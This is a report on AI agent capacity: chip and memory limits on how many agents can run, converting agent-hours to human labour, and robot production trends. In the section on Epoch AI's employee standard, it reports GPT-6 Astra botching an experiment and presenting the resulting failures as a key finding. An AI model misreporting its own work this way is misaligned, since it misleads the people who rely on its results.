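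The number of tokens a chip produces also depends on how it is used. In the Blackwell estimate, longer requests cut the output of the same hardware 40-fold. Epoch AI's 2025 estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day is based partly on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, so OpenAI might not be able to produce nearly as many for agents on long projects. But Nishball and colleagues show software improvements alone raising the output of a single Nvidia B300 from about 1,000 to 14,000 tokens a second.

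Cost-based counts also go out of date quickly. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. Milkweed had assumed a tenfold annual fall in calculating that the world's chips could do the work of 10 per cent of knowledge workers in 2026 and all of them in 2027. But an hour of AI work may not get cheaper if customers respond to lower prices by choosing better models. Most of Anthropic's volume moved from its mid-priced Sonnet models to the more expensive Opus, according to Nishball and colleagues, although by September Fortune was reporting that companies were steering employees back towards cheaper models.

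Dividing a budget by an hourly cost also assumes that twice the money buys twice the work. METR (2026) found otherwise in a trial on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated that people need about $2,500 of labour for each 1 per cent improvement. It then gave the problem to several AI agents and tracked their progress against their spending. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no improvements that held up when METR rechecked them. The newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made real improvements and were better value than people on small budgets, but people were better value by the time the budget reached about $3,000.

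METR suggests that agents can find only certain kinds of improvement, so a second run adds little once the first has found them. A company that spends $3 million on agents for a single problem like this one won't get a thousand times what it gets for $3,000. It might come closer if it split the money among a thousand separate problems.

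## How many AI agents can the world's chips run, and how fast is that number growing?

Denain and colleagues estimated 7 million workers from the number of tokens that OpenAI's chips could produce in a day. Another method counts the agents that chips can run at once. For agents on long projects, that number depends mostly on memory.

### Why memory fills up first

Language models handle a request in two stages. During prefill, the model processes the request's text in parallel and stores intermediate results for every token in the KV cache to avoid recomputing them. During decoding, it writes its answer one token at a time. On every pass, the chips must fetch the model's parameters, or weights, and each session's KV cache from high-bandwidth memory. Prefill keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy, but during decoding they are mostly idle, waiting for data.

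Epoch AI worked through an example with Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, running on a rack of 72 connected Nvidia GB200 chips. The weights take up 500 gigabytes, and the rack takes about 0.9 milliseconds to read them. That time is the same for one session or several hundred, so serving many sessions together is more efficient. However, the rack also has to read each session's context.

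With short requests of 8,000 tokens and answers of 1,000 tokens, a rack's total output rises until it serves about 870 sessions at once. Beyond that, the rack's arithmetic speed limits its output, so extra sessions only slow the others down.

Agents use much more context. Epoch AI's figures imply that Kimi K2.6 stores about 35 kilobytes per token, so an agent with 128,000 tokens of context fills about 4.5 gigabytes. A rack of the newer GB300 chips has 20.7 terabytes of memory. The model's weights take up half a terabyte, which leaves room for about 4,500 of these agents, or 63 per chip.

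If an operator fills the rack's memory with agents, each agent runs slowly. The rack can read 576 terabytes a second, so one pass through its whole memory takes 36 milliseconds. Each new token requires such a pass, which limits each agent to 28 tokens a second. Epoch AI compared its calculations with 111 test runs of the closely related Kimi K2.5 and found that the chips achieved about 30 per cent of their stated memory bandwidth. At that rate, each agent would produce about 8 tokens a second. Speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts several tokens ahead and the large model checks them in one pass, might triple the speed to 25. Epoch AI assumes that users expect at least 35, so the operator would have to run fewer agents than the memory can hold.

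Kimi K2.6 already saves memory by storing its context in compressed form. This roughly quadruples the arithmetic needed to consult the context, but it uses arithmetic units that would otherwise sit idle. Operators can also move stored context to ordinary computer memory or solid-state drives, though SemiAnalysis warns that they need to do this efficiently. Once memory stops being the limit, the network between chips is often the next limit, according to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026).

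Epoch AI's estimate that the world's Blackwell chips could generate 500 million tokens a second with long requests is probably too low for agents. It assumes that every request is new, so the chips must process all 128,000 tokens before generating any output. When an agent takes its next step, most of that text would already be in memory. The range of one to nine workers per H100-equivalent comes from the same estimate, so it is probably too low as well.

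### Measuring agents per chip

The number of agents a chip can run depends on each agent's speed and context length. AgentPerf, a hardware test run by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, specifies both. It replays recorded coding sessions of up to 200 turns, with requests that range from 5,000 to 131,000 tokens and average about 27,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf Methodology*, the simulated agents also pause after using a tool, typically for about a second.

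At its launch in June 2026, the AA-AgentPerf test added agents until the service fell below a set standard. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) lists three standards for the open model DeepSeek V4 Pro. The loosest requires 20 tokens a second and a first token within 10 seconds. The strictest requires 180 tokens a second and a first token within 3 seconds. Three-quarters of requests must meet the speed target, and 95 per cent must meet the waiting-time target.

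In the first results, a GB300 ran 57.5 agents and the older H200 ran only 1.4, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA GB300 Dominates Agentic AI Workloads With 20x Performance Leap Over Hopper*. Software may explain part of the gap, since Nvidia tuned the GB300 system itself, while Artificial Analysis set up the H200 system and cautioned that it might have more room to improve.

The number of agents that chips can run also depends on the size of the system. A model the size of Kimi K2.6 would fill 44 per cent of the memory in a group of eight H200s, but only 2 per cent in a GB300 rack.

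Wccftech also reports 61,400 agents per megawatt for the GB300, but that figure counts only the electricity used by the chips and their memory. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) puts the server power for each GB300 at 1,944 watts and adds about 14 per cent for other computing equipment. On those figures, a megawatt supports about 26,000 agents, not counting the electricity used for cooling.

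Epoch AI calculates its index of agent capacity, the Inference Performance Index, from chip specifications, including memory and communication between chips, rather than from measurements. The index assumes nearly ten times as much stored context per request as the average in AgentPerf. One GB300 equals eight H200s on the index, but 41 in the AgentPerf results.

The index probably overstates the number of agents, since a GB300 reached only about half its calculated throughput in Epoch AI's own test. The growth rate would still be right if every chip fell short by the same proportion. AgentPerf gives some reason to doubt that they do, because older chips seem to lose more of their theoretical capacity than newer ones. Artificial Analysis now leads with a curve of total throughput against speed, which shows more of the trade-off between the two than a single count of agents does.

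### From memory shipments to millions of agents

In October 2026, Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, applied this kind of measurement to the world's supply of chips. The supply of high-bandwidth memory limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, so the calculation starts there:

**GB300-equivalents = memory shipped in 2025–2027 ÷ memory per GB300**

**agents = GB300-equivalents × agents per GB300**

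The 2027 shipments, and some of those for 2026, are projections. Epoch AI based its estimate of agents per chip on serving benchmarks and the cost of an agent-hour. By this estimate, the hardware could run 33 million to 171 million agents at once using the most capable models of 2026. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs far less hardware per agent, the same chips could run about 1.9 billion.

Li and Bye compared agents with employees by hours worked. An agent that never stops works 168 hours a week, as many as 4.2 employees working 40 hours each. The frontier agents would match the hours of about 140 million to 700 million full-time workers, and the DeepSeek agents would match those of about 8 billion. The United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers. The comparison covers only hours, and an agent may produce much more or much less in an hour than a person does.

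At AgentPerf's figure of 57.5 DeepSeek agents per GB300, running the estimated 1.9 billion agents would take roughly 33 million chips. Each of those chips would run between one and five frontier agents. A Blackwell chip counts as about 2.5 H100s in 8-bit arithmetic, so the total is about 83 million H100-equivalents. That is plausible, because The Decoder reported a world stock of just over 15 million in January 2026, and growth of 2.5-fold a year would raise it to about 94 million by January 2028.

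The world has about 83 million H100-equivalents, each of which can run between 0.4 and 2 frontier agents, or about 23 agents using DeepSeek V4 Pro. Converting hardware to workers depends on this number of agents per H100-equivalent, which varies more than 50-fold with the choice of model.

Li and Bye's figures describe potential supply, and fewer agents would be at work by the end of 2027. Epoch AI assumes that chips go into service between half a quarter and two quarters after Nvidia records the sale. If sales grow 2.5-fold a year, many of the chips sold over three years are sold near the end, so a delay of half a quarter would leave about 12 per cent of the three-year total not yet in service at the end of 2027. A delay of two quarters would leave 39 per cent.

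Companies will also use many of the chips for training and research. If they devoted 44 per cent to inference, the share Epoch AI estimated for OpenAI in 2025, the range would fall to between 15 and 75 million frontier agents. In their revenue calculation, Li and Bye assume only 20 per cent of the computing power serves paying customers, which would leave 7 to 34 million agents.

### Fewer agents, but faster ones

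In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research, the workforce is smaller but its agents are much faster. A supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), illustrates the trade-off between number and speed with 1,000 hypothetical inference chips, each with 17.8 terabytes of memory. If every chip ran its own copy of a 10-trillion-parameter model and filled its memory with sessions, the chips could serve 440,000 agents at 45 tokens a second. If each copy were instead spread across ten chips and served only ten agents, the chips could serve 1,000 agents at 1,350 tokens a second. Each agent would be 30 times faster, but total output would fall from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.4 million.

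Dean expected a leading company to choose something in between. In the forecast, the company runs 300,000 AI researchers at 230 tokens a second in early 2027 and 600,000 at 430 by the end of the year. Dean's summary instead gives about a million copies at 500 words a second for the end of the year, which would be more than twice the output. Even 430 tokens a second is far above the roughly 30 to 60 that Epoch AI found for leading commercial models in spring 2026.

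The two forecasts look further apart than they are because Dean counted only the AI agents doing research inside one company. The company has 15 to 20 per cent of the world's computing power and uses 6 per cent of its share to run these agents. By late 2027, 35 per cent of the company's computing power goes to experiments, 22 per cent to generating training data, 20 per cent to training and 13 per cent to customers. Dean kept the agents' share small because they would already be plentiful, while chips to test their ideas would be scarce. Dean expected companies to put more weight on speed from 2028, as additional copies became less useful.

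If all 100 million H100-equivalents in Dean's forecast ran agents at the same rate, they would run about 60 million agents, which is within Epoch AI's range for frontier models. Dean's example also allows about 25 gigabytes of memory for 20,000 tokens of context, whereas Kimi K2.6 needs 0.7 gigabytes.

### How fast capacity is growing

Counts of the world's AI chips are estimates, because Nvidia doesn't regularly publish unit sales. Epoch AI estimates sales by dividing Nvidia's AI chip revenue by estimated chip prices, then checks the result against the company's statement that it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the generation that includes the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell chips by October 2025.

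Epoch AI has published several growth rates, which measure different things:

| Quantity | Period | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| New computing power sold each quarter | since 2022 | 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| New computing power sold each quarter | since 2024 | 2.5-fold | 9 months |
| Total computing power, 8-bit | year to mid-2026 | 2.6-fold | 9 months |
| Memory bandwidth shipped | recent trend | 4.0- to 4.5-fold | 6 months |
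| Capacity to run agents | year to mid-2026 | 4.6-fold | 5 months |

The first two rows differ because they cover different periods. The 3.3-fold rate, from Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds*, includes 2023, when sales grew about sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Leaving out 2023 lowers the rate to 2.5-fold. Despite the title, Emberson fitted the trend to quarterly sales, not to the total number of chips in existence. The 3.3-fold estimate has a fairly wide 90 per cent interval of 2.7 to 4.1, according to *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026).

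The total stock of computing power responds to changes in sales with a delay. Suppose companies sold one unit in 2022, six in 2023, and 2.5 times as much in each following year. The total sold would rise from 7 units at the end of 2023 to 22 in 2024, 59.5 in 2025 and about 153 in 2026. Its annual growth would be 3.1-fold, then 2.7-fold, then 2.6-fold, approaching the growth rate of sales. A few years after a boom like this, we would therefore expect the stock to be growing about 2.6-fold a year.

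Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* also makes no explicit deduction from the stock figures for chips that have worn out or been replaced. This makes little difference while most chips are new, but it will matter more if sales slow.

Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but Epoch AI found that the evidence was not statistically significant. Any slowdown might only reflect a pause between chip generations, since Nvidia had recorded no sales of its next chip, Rubin, by the end of July 2026. Other suppliers were speeding up. Epoch AI estimates that Broadcom's third-quarter shipments of the chips it makes for Google had the computing power of 2 million H100s, twice as much as in the second quarter.

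Agent capacity grew faster than computing power because newer chips have more memory and read it faster. Epoch AI calculates the growth in memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips read memory, by multiplying the number of each type of chip shipped each quarter by that chip's bandwidth. The main difficulty is Nvidia's Hopper generation, because the company's accounts don't separate the H100 from the H200, which has 76 per cent more memory.

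That advantage can't last indefinitely, because if memory keeps growing faster than arithmetic, arithmetic eventually becomes the limit, and agent capacity can then grow no faster than computing power. In May 2026, Epoch AI expected the capacity to serve a fixed model to grow 3.4-fold a year until 2032, in line with its estimate at the time for growth in computing power. If computing power grows at the more recent rate of 2.5-fold a year, capacity would grow about 240-fold over six years instead of 1,500-fold.

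### Cheaper agents or better ones

These hardware measures assume the model stays the same, but models also become more efficient. Epoch AI found that the cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill had fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. It also reports that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold a year. If each dollar bought 13 times as much of the same performance, the company could run about 52 times as many agents of the same quality each year. Multiplying the 13-fold fall by growth in the number of agents the hardware can run, rather than by growth in spending, would probably count better hardware twice, because better hardware also lowers the cost of reaching a given score.

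Companies spend much of the saving on better agents. Kimi K2.6 scores about as well on Epoch AI's general capability index as GPT-5 did in August 2025. GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, scores eight points higher and costs 7.5 times as much per token written. A company that always uses the best model may therefore benefit little from the 13-fold fall in cost.

The best agents also take on longer tasks, which can require more computation per hour of human work they replace, as Ord found with GPT-5.

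Demand inside the AI companies is rising even faster. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. A year of monthly doubling would be a 4,096-fold increase, so this rate can't continue for long. The growth comes from more agents, longer sessions and perhaps more expensive models, and the total doesn't show how much each contributes. Epoch AI's rough indicators suggest that industry-wide demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, roughly three times as fast as the supply Epoch projected.

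How fast the AI workforce grows therefore depends partly on what counts as a worker. The number of agents able to do a fixed set of tasks could grow more than tenfold a year. The number of frontier agents could grow much more slowly, and wouldn't grow at all if next year's best agent needed 4.6 times as much capacity as this year's. Dean predicted that AI researchers would shrink the best model from 10 trillion parameters to 2 trillion during 2027 while making it more capable. That prediction depends on the rapid automation of research that the scenario assumes.

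### What could slow the growth

Memory is the most immediate limit on the number of chips. Dean expected manufacturers of high-bandwidth memory to double their output each year, but thought newer designs would be harder to make, so growth would be about 1.65-fold. The same applied to advanced packaging, the process that joins memory to processors. With chips becoming 1.35 times more efficient each year, computing power would grow about 2.2-fold a year, slightly below what Epoch AI has since measured for sales.

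Silicon wafers, from which manufacturers cut the processors, were less of a concern at first. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3 per cent of the two most advanced production lines at TSMC, the leading chip manufacturer. But Dean expected wafers to limit growth in chip production to about 25 per cent a year after 2027. With the same efficiency gains, computing power would then double about every 16 months.

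The ordinary computers that agents need to run their tools also compete with AI chips for memory. Both use DRAM, which is stacked to make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips. Wccftech's *Agentic AI Pushes CPUs to Pack 400 GB of Memory* reports that data centres once had eight AI chips for every general-purpose processor, but now have four and may eventually have one. Samsung, a major memory manufacturer, expects the DRAM shortage to be worse in 2027 than in 2026.

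Electricity may delay installation even if the chips arrive on time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that the chips it tracked in early 2026 would draw over 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, not counting servers and buildings. 33 million GB300s would need about 73 gigawatts, at about 2.2 kilowatts each including other computing equipment. Dean forecast that the world's AI data centres would need 62 gigawatts by the end of 2027, including 50 gigawatts in the United States, or about 3.5 per cent of the country's generating capacity. The national total looks manageable, but each data centre still needs a connection and enough power at its site.

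Someone also has to pay for the chips. Dean forecast that spending on AI data centres would be $1 trillion in 2027. Li and Bye calculate that leading AI developers would have annual revenue of roughly $1 trillion by the end of that year if their revenue kept growing fivefold a year. Their main estimate of the number of agents implies revenue of $2.6 to $5.3 trillion at current prices, assuming only 20 per cent of the hardware serves customers. That is $9 to $92 for each hour an agent runs, and companies would have to buy those hours 24 hours a day.

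Current prices are unlikely to last until the end of 2027. If the price of a fixed level of performance fell 47 per cent a quarter, it would drop about 24-fold in the five quarters to that date. The same agents would then bring in roughly $110 to $220 billion. To earn trillions, AI companies would have to sell far more agents or much better ones. Li and Bye warn that demand may grow too slowly, leaving a glut of agents and expensive hardware.

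Frontier developers can still increase their computing power faster than the world's chip supply grows by taking a larger share of it. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20 to 30 per cent of global AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI. At the end of that year, OpenAI had about 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million, and Anthropic had about 1.2 million. Their combined total was about five times what it had been a year earlier. If it kept growing at that rate while the world's stock grew 2.6-fold a year, the two companies would be using every AI chip in the world by mid-2028. Their growth would have to slow before then, because other companies need chips too, and eventually it could be no faster than the growth in supply.

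## When does a running AI agent count as a human worker?

Epoch AI estimates that the chips shipped through 2027 could run 33 million to 171 million frontier agents at once. These are running sessions, and an hour of running isn't necessarily an hour of useful work. An agent may fail, produce something that a person has to check, or repeat another agent's work. It may also work much faster than an employee. Converting agent-hours into human labour therefore requires adjusting for the share of tasks the agent can do, its success rate, the labour needed to check and redo its work, its speed, and how well many agents can divide one job.

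### From agent-hours to labour

Most of these corrections fit into a formula for the last term of the conversion from hardware to workers:

**human-equivalents per agent = hours × speed × (success rate − checking) × division**

Hours are the agent's weekly running time divided by 40. Speed is the number of hours of human work the agent attempts in one hour. The success rate is the share of that work that meets the employer's standard. Checking is the human time needed to review each hour's worth of attempted work. Division is how much each agent contributes when many work on the same job, as a share of what it would contribute alone. It equals 1 when every agent has a separate task.

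Take a hypothetical agent that works three times as fast as a person and succeeds 60 per cent of the time. A reviewer needs 12 minutes, or 0.2 hours, to check what a person would have taken an hour to do. If the agent runs 40 hours a week on its own tasks:

**1 × 3 × (0.6 − 0.2) × 1 = 1.2 workers**

If the agent runs all 168 hours of the week, it counts as about five workers. The formula doesn't count failed tasks as done, so it makes no separate deduction for redoing them when they go back in the queue. It understates the loss from failures if they do damage, or if someone spends hours trying to rescue a bad draft.

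The agent that counts as five workers also needs two and a half full-time reviewers. At that rate, 33 million to 171 million agents would need 83 million to 431 million reviewers, and the United States has only about 100 million knowledge workers. Once reviewers run short, faster agents don't increase the amount of approved work. In an hour, a reviewer can check attempted work that would take a person five hours, of which three hours' worth succeeds. Each reviewer can therefore approve the work of at most three people. To get more from the same reviewers, a company needs agents that fail less often or work that is quicker to check.

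The share of tasks that agents can do limits how much human labour they can replace. If agents can do 30 per cent of the work in a company of 1,000 people, they can replace the labour of at most 300. Additional agents would be idle unless the company took on more work that agents can do.

Some estimates of the AI workforce already include some of these corrections. Denain and colleagues divided the tokens OpenAI could produce by the tokens needed for a day's work, so multiplying their result by the agent's speed would count speed twice.

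### What counts as success

An agent's success rate depends heavily on the standard its work must meet. Fortune (2026) describes an MIT study that scored AI work from 1 to 9, with 7 meaning a manager could use it without edits. In late 2025, AI models reached a 7 on roughly 65 per cent of tasks. Their chance of reaching a 9, or "superior", never exceeded 50 per cent, however much time they had.

Success rates are far lower on the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on freelance projects such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human evaluators compare each result with a paid professional's work. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 matched or beat the professional on 15.8 per cent of projects, up from 2.5 per cent for the best agent when the index came out. With a 15.8 per cent success rate and 12 minutes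 of checking per hour of work, the agent in the example would use more labour than it supplied.

Checking may also get harder as agents improve. In a knowledge-work test reported by The Decoder, weaker models missed files or returned unusable results, which a reviewer can spot quickly. Stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could be found only by combining several sources. A reviewer may have to repeat much of the work to find such an error.

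Consistency also affects how much checking people have to do. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5 per cent of questions correctly on all five attempts in a test of financial and data analysis, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its average success rate on a single attempt must therefore lie between 62.5 and 92.5 per cent. Unless an employer knows which questions the model always gets right, someone has to check every answer.

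### Epoch AI's employee standard

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports a test of those two models and four others on real work tasks from Epoch AI. None of the six met the standard Epoch AI sets for its employees, including the two that lead its general capability index.

Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round, published in October, that had 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and research design. Each of six models received about as much context as a new employee would, along with its own workspace and Google account. It had one attempt at each task, with no human help.

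In *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI scored AI models' work against the criteria it would apply to an employee's. A score of 100 per cent would mean that Epoch could safely hand the task over to AI. The top-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65 per cent.

That score doesn't mean either model counts as 65 per cent of a worker. Epoch AI would have rejected or revised every piece of this work if an employee had submitted it, and the models may have met mainly the easier criteria. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22 per cent of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. A reviewer would need to understand the experiment well to catch that mistake.

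A flawed draft still saves labour if repairing it takes less time than starting again. If a person can check and fix a draft in six hours, but would have needed ten to do the whole task, the agent saves four hours. But when the Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job in February 2026, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote an article with so many problems that he would rather have rewritten it from scratch. Ho put the chance of AI doing this task well enough by the end of 2026 at 5 per cent, rising to 50 per cent by around late 2028 or early 2029.

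The test covers a single employer and a small number of tasks. It also can't show what share of Epoch AI's work agents can already do, because Epoch AI dropped chart-making from the October test for being too easy. Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable basic chart on its first try, and Epoch AI now partly automates that task. Agents are also replacing some labour elsewhere. In an Epoch AI survey of 1,106 employed American adults, one in five said that AI now does work they used to give to a colleague or contractor.

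### More code, but not as much more software

Software development offers the best evidence on how much of an agent's activity ends up in a finished product. Developers save related code changes as a commit, ask colleagues to review and merge changes through a pull request, and package finished versions as releases. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracked these stages for more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. It compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, because many apparent non-adopters today may be using AI privately.

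The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. The last column converts each increase into extra workers, assuming that doubling a developer's output is equivalent to adding one colleague.

| Measure | Output compared with no AI tools | Implied extra workers per developer |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times | 16.3 |
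| Commits | 2.8 times | 1.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times | 1.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times | 0.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 times | 0.3 |

Commits rose by 180 per cent but releases by only 30 per cent, so a count based on commits gives six times as many extra workers as one based on releases. Releases may understate the gain if each release now contains more features, while lines of code almost certainly overstate it.

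Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to the stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. Their results are consistent with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and the human effort at the next stage, so one is a poor replacement for the other. At a stage with that elasticity and equal weights on the two inputs, doubling the amount of code while human effort stays fixed would raise output by about 21 per cent, and unlimited code would raise it by only 26 per cent. Agents could ease this bottleneck by writing code that needs less review or by taking over the later stages themselves.

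In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software firm told its engineers to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the firm's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The number of merged pull requests per developer did not approach double until the tenth month. It rose by about 12 per cent when a developer started using AI, then kept rising as the developer gained experience with the tools. Under the study's strictest controls for changes over time, the increase was 1.5-fold.

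The additional pull requests were larger than before, so developers hadn't just split their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the firm placed no limits on AI use, and most of the improvement came in newer code, with little in the older systems. He and colleagues regard the results as an upper bound for the industry. The company also didn't assign the tools at random, so the exact effect is uncertain.

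The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. Automated review soon covered more of them than human review, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. In open-source projects, *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that 79 per cent of merged pull requests written by people with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. Skipping review removes the work of checking from the formula, but some of the work saved may be needed later to fix faults. At the company, though, developers didn't reverse or repair merged changes more often than before. If that continues, automated review could remove much of the bottleneck.

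### Dividing one job among many agents

Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that millions of virtual researchers speed up research only if someone can divide it into different useful tasks, run the tasks at the same time and combine the results. Trammell calls the tools for doing this, such as software that coordinates teams of agents, parallelisation technology. The tasks must differ because a second research team that makes the same discovery as the first adds nothing new, whereas a second identical factory doubles the output of goods.

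In Trammell's model, progress depends on whichever is scarcer, researchers or the capacity to coordinate them. If a company has a million AI researchers but can coordinate only 100,000, the other 900,000 add nothing. If coordination improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort grows, the usual prediction of accelerating progress still holds. Slower improvement could delay the acceleration. If coordination improves only fast enough to sustain exponential growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without making it keep rising indefinitely.

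Part of the difficulty is that some steps have to wait for others. Suppose a project would take one agent 100 days, including ten days of experiments that must run one after another. Ten agents could finish in 19 days, and 1,000 agents in just over ten. The division term in the formula, which is how much each agent contributes compared with one working alone, would be about 0.53 for ten agents and 0.01 for 1,000. If a thousand agents answered separate customer enquiries, each would contribute almost as much as it would alone, so the same agents could count as many more workers in customer service than in research.

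Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents the same research problem, such as training a small language model faster, and comparing their progress over a fixed period. METR's NanoGPT trial, in which agents lost their cost advantage over people as budgets grew, came close to this experiment, but it varied spending rather than the number of agents working at once. Its result therefore mixes the difficulty of dividing the work with the growing difficulty of finding further improvements.

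Anthropic's demonstration is more favourable to large teams. The company says that Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 agents for eight days and produced a working prototype of an operating system, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. If 1,000 agents ran throughout, they ran for a total of 192,000 hours, about as many as one person would work full-time in 96 years. The result suggests that agents can divide a large engineering project, at least when many similar systems already exist. But without a comparison run using 100 agents, we can't tell how much the other 900 contributed.

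Computing power imposes a separate limit, because AI researchers need chips for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case in which the supply of computing power stays fixed and the number of AI researchers grows without limit. With an elasticity of about 0.83 between researchers and computing power, progress becomes at most about 30 times faster. With equal weights and the elasticity of 0.25 that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, it would become only 1.26 times faster. The software estimate concerns different inputs and may not apply to AI research, but the ceiling depends heavily on the elasticity, which researchers have barely measured.

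Trammell doesn't claim that these limits will prevent an explosion in AI progress. He thinks coordination has usually kept up with the supply of researchers, and that it may improve sharply when machines take over.

### Why a count may be too low

Copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge and share code and experimental records, so each copy doesn't need years of training. If a company hires 1,000 people and each needs three months to learn the job, training takes 250 years of labour. With AI workers, the company could prepare one and copy it. It could also upgrade every copy at once by switching to a better model, rather than improving its workers one at a time. Identical copies tend to make the same mistakes, though. Trammell suggests that Albert Einstein and Niels Bohr together may have made faster progress in quantum mechanics than a hundred copies of Einstein would have.

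Counting total hours of work leaves out the value of speed. According to thezvi in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, customers can run Fable 5.2 two and a half times faster for twice the price. At that speed, a chain of reasoning that normally takes ten days would take four, although experiments that take a fixed time would be no quicker.

Agents also do work that no employer would have paid a person to do. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick describes asking Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn $20,000 a year. It considered 22 ideas and chose a newsletter that would tell equipment sellers about upcoming park and water projects. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the first issues. A count of human-equivalents would include the many hours a person would have needed to read those agendas, but the newsletter's value depends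 on whether equipment sellers subscribe.

### Who would use all this labour?

Agents' capacity is useful only if customers want what it can produce. Suppose a company has 100 people doing work that agents can also do, and it adds agents equivalent to 900 more. It can now produce ten times as much, but if customers want only twice as much, 800 of the 1,000 human-equivalents have nothing to do. Lower prices would attract some buyers, but after a 90 per cent price cut, customers would have to buy ten times as much just to keep revenue the same.

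Demirer and colleagues found signs of this problem in four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, but the total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. A growing share of new apps fail to attract even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them.

Demand for agents is still strong, and demand for tokens is growing faster than supply, according to Epoch AI's rough indicators. Part of that demand comes from AI companies' own research, which can use a great deal of labour without outside customers, although Trammell's limits would apply to it. Other companies need time to reorganise their work around agents. The software firm that He and colleagues studied took ten months to double its pull requests, even with unlimited access to AI tools. The world's capacity to run agents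 grows about 3.6-fold in ten months at the 4.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI measured.

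## How many robots are made today, and how fast could production rise?

A company with a spare chip can start another AI agent in seconds, but someone has to build every robot. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates how quickly factories could increase robot production if robots became able to do most manual work. The study, written for Epoch AI, assumes that ordinary human engineers, managers and factory workers run the expansion, and it mostly leaves out robots that build other robots.

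### What factories make now

The study covers five types of robot, with doubling times based on production from 2022 to 2025.

| Robot type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Quadrupeds (robot dogs) | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | 98 months |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 42 months |
| Drones | 16 million | 33 months |

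Humanoids have the shortest doubling time, but it is the least reliable. Going from a few hundred robots a year to a few thousand is much easier than going from 500,000 to a million. Few humanoids can do much useful work, so most buyers want them for research or marketing, and sales so far are a poor guide to what employers would buy. Denain and Rivière trust the trend for quadrupeds more, because companies use them for inspection and security. Chinese manufacturers now sell basic quadrupeds for about $1,600, over 90 per cent less than Boston Dynamics charges.

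Extending the trends to 2031 gives about 75 million humanoids, 24 million quadrupeds, 312 million drones and 593 million wheeled robots. These seem to be totals for all robots built by then, because annual output of wheeled robots would reach only about 110 million with a 42-month doubling time.

Humanoid production has kept up its pace of growth in 2026, although the exact number of robots is unknown. ChinaTechNews' *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (2026) lists worldwide estimates of 19,100 and 22,000 for the first half of the year, and a Chinese industry alliance's claim of over 30,000 for Chinese companies alone. TechNode's *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1* (2026) reports that the market researcher IDC counts just over 19,000 from China, or 77.9 per cent of the total, which implies more than 24,000 worldwide. The lowest worldwide estimate, 19,100,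 comes from the research firm Smart Analytics Global, which had counted 5,100 a year earlier, according to WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026). Even that estimate implies 3.7-fold growth in a year, or a doubling time of just over six months.

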